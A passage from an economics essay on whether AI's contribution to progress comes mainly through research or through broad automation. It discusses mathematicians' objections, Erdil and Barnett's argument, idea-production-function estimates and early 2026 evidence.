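Some leading mathematicians object to counting theorems at all. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They believe AI companies harm the field by using famous problems as a benchmark. One respondent to the survey said that mathematicians used to both solve problems and explain the solutions, but that their role seems to be shrinking to explaining.

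If the medallists are right, the loss formula needs a different v, one that gives less weight to proving a theorem first and more to helping other people understand it. Counting proofs would then overstate how well machines replace mathematicians, and driving students out of mathematics would do direct harm, because fewer people would understand it.

The medallists' argument is stronger as a claim about what mathematics is for than as a prediction that technological progress will stop without human mathematicians. An engineer can rely on a correct theorem without following its proof, as most people rely on software whose code they have never read. Understanding does help with later discoveries, because someone who understands a method can apply it to a new problem, but AI may be able to do that too.

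### Research or broad automation

The argument so far assumes that AI affects progress mainly through research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. They argued that research spending explains only a modest part of past growth, and that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They also argued that a researcher's job requires so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too.

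The idea production function supports part of this. Suppose AI doubles research effort overnight in the economy used earlier, where productivity grows by 1 percent a year and φ is −2. Productivity would be about 8 percent higher after ten years than otherwise, and 26 percent higher in the long run. If AI instead doubled the effective workforce, and there were enough machines and buildings to match, output would double immediately.

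One reply is that research and broad automation are not alternatives, because research on AI is how AI becomes able to do other work. Jaffe and Sherburn cite a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025) in which AI improves its own software, the improved AI makes further improvements, and progress becomes rapid without more chips. Research on AI might be a tiny share of output and still determine when everything else is automated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would be less than a year away if the acceleration METR found kept compounding, but calls that extrapolation naive.

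A second objection is that the figures for past growth may understate what research contributed. Such estimates usually start from what firms earn on their research. If innovators keep as little of the surplus as Nordhaus estimated, most of the benefit goes to other people, and the estimates can easily miss it. Jones attributes half of American growth to the growing number of researchers.

The data from 2026 are inconclusive. Lichtenberg reports that a quarter of American workplaces use AI and that its largest measurable effect on employment so far comes from building data centres. Research has sped up inside at least one company, Anthropic, while there is little sign of broad automation in payrolls. Erdil and Barnett's argument suggests the opposite order. But Anthropic's researchers still direct the work, so AI has not yet done a researcher's whole job, and Erdil and Barnett's claim about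 whether research or broad automation will be worth more concerns the decades ahead.

If AI can do all of a researcher's job only once it can do nearly everyone else's, then by the time millions of people are idle, AI will also be able to produce most of the ideas they would have had. The danger to progress is greater earlier, when AI can do a junior programmer's job or a doctoral student's first project but still depends on experienced people to choose the approach and catch its mistakes.
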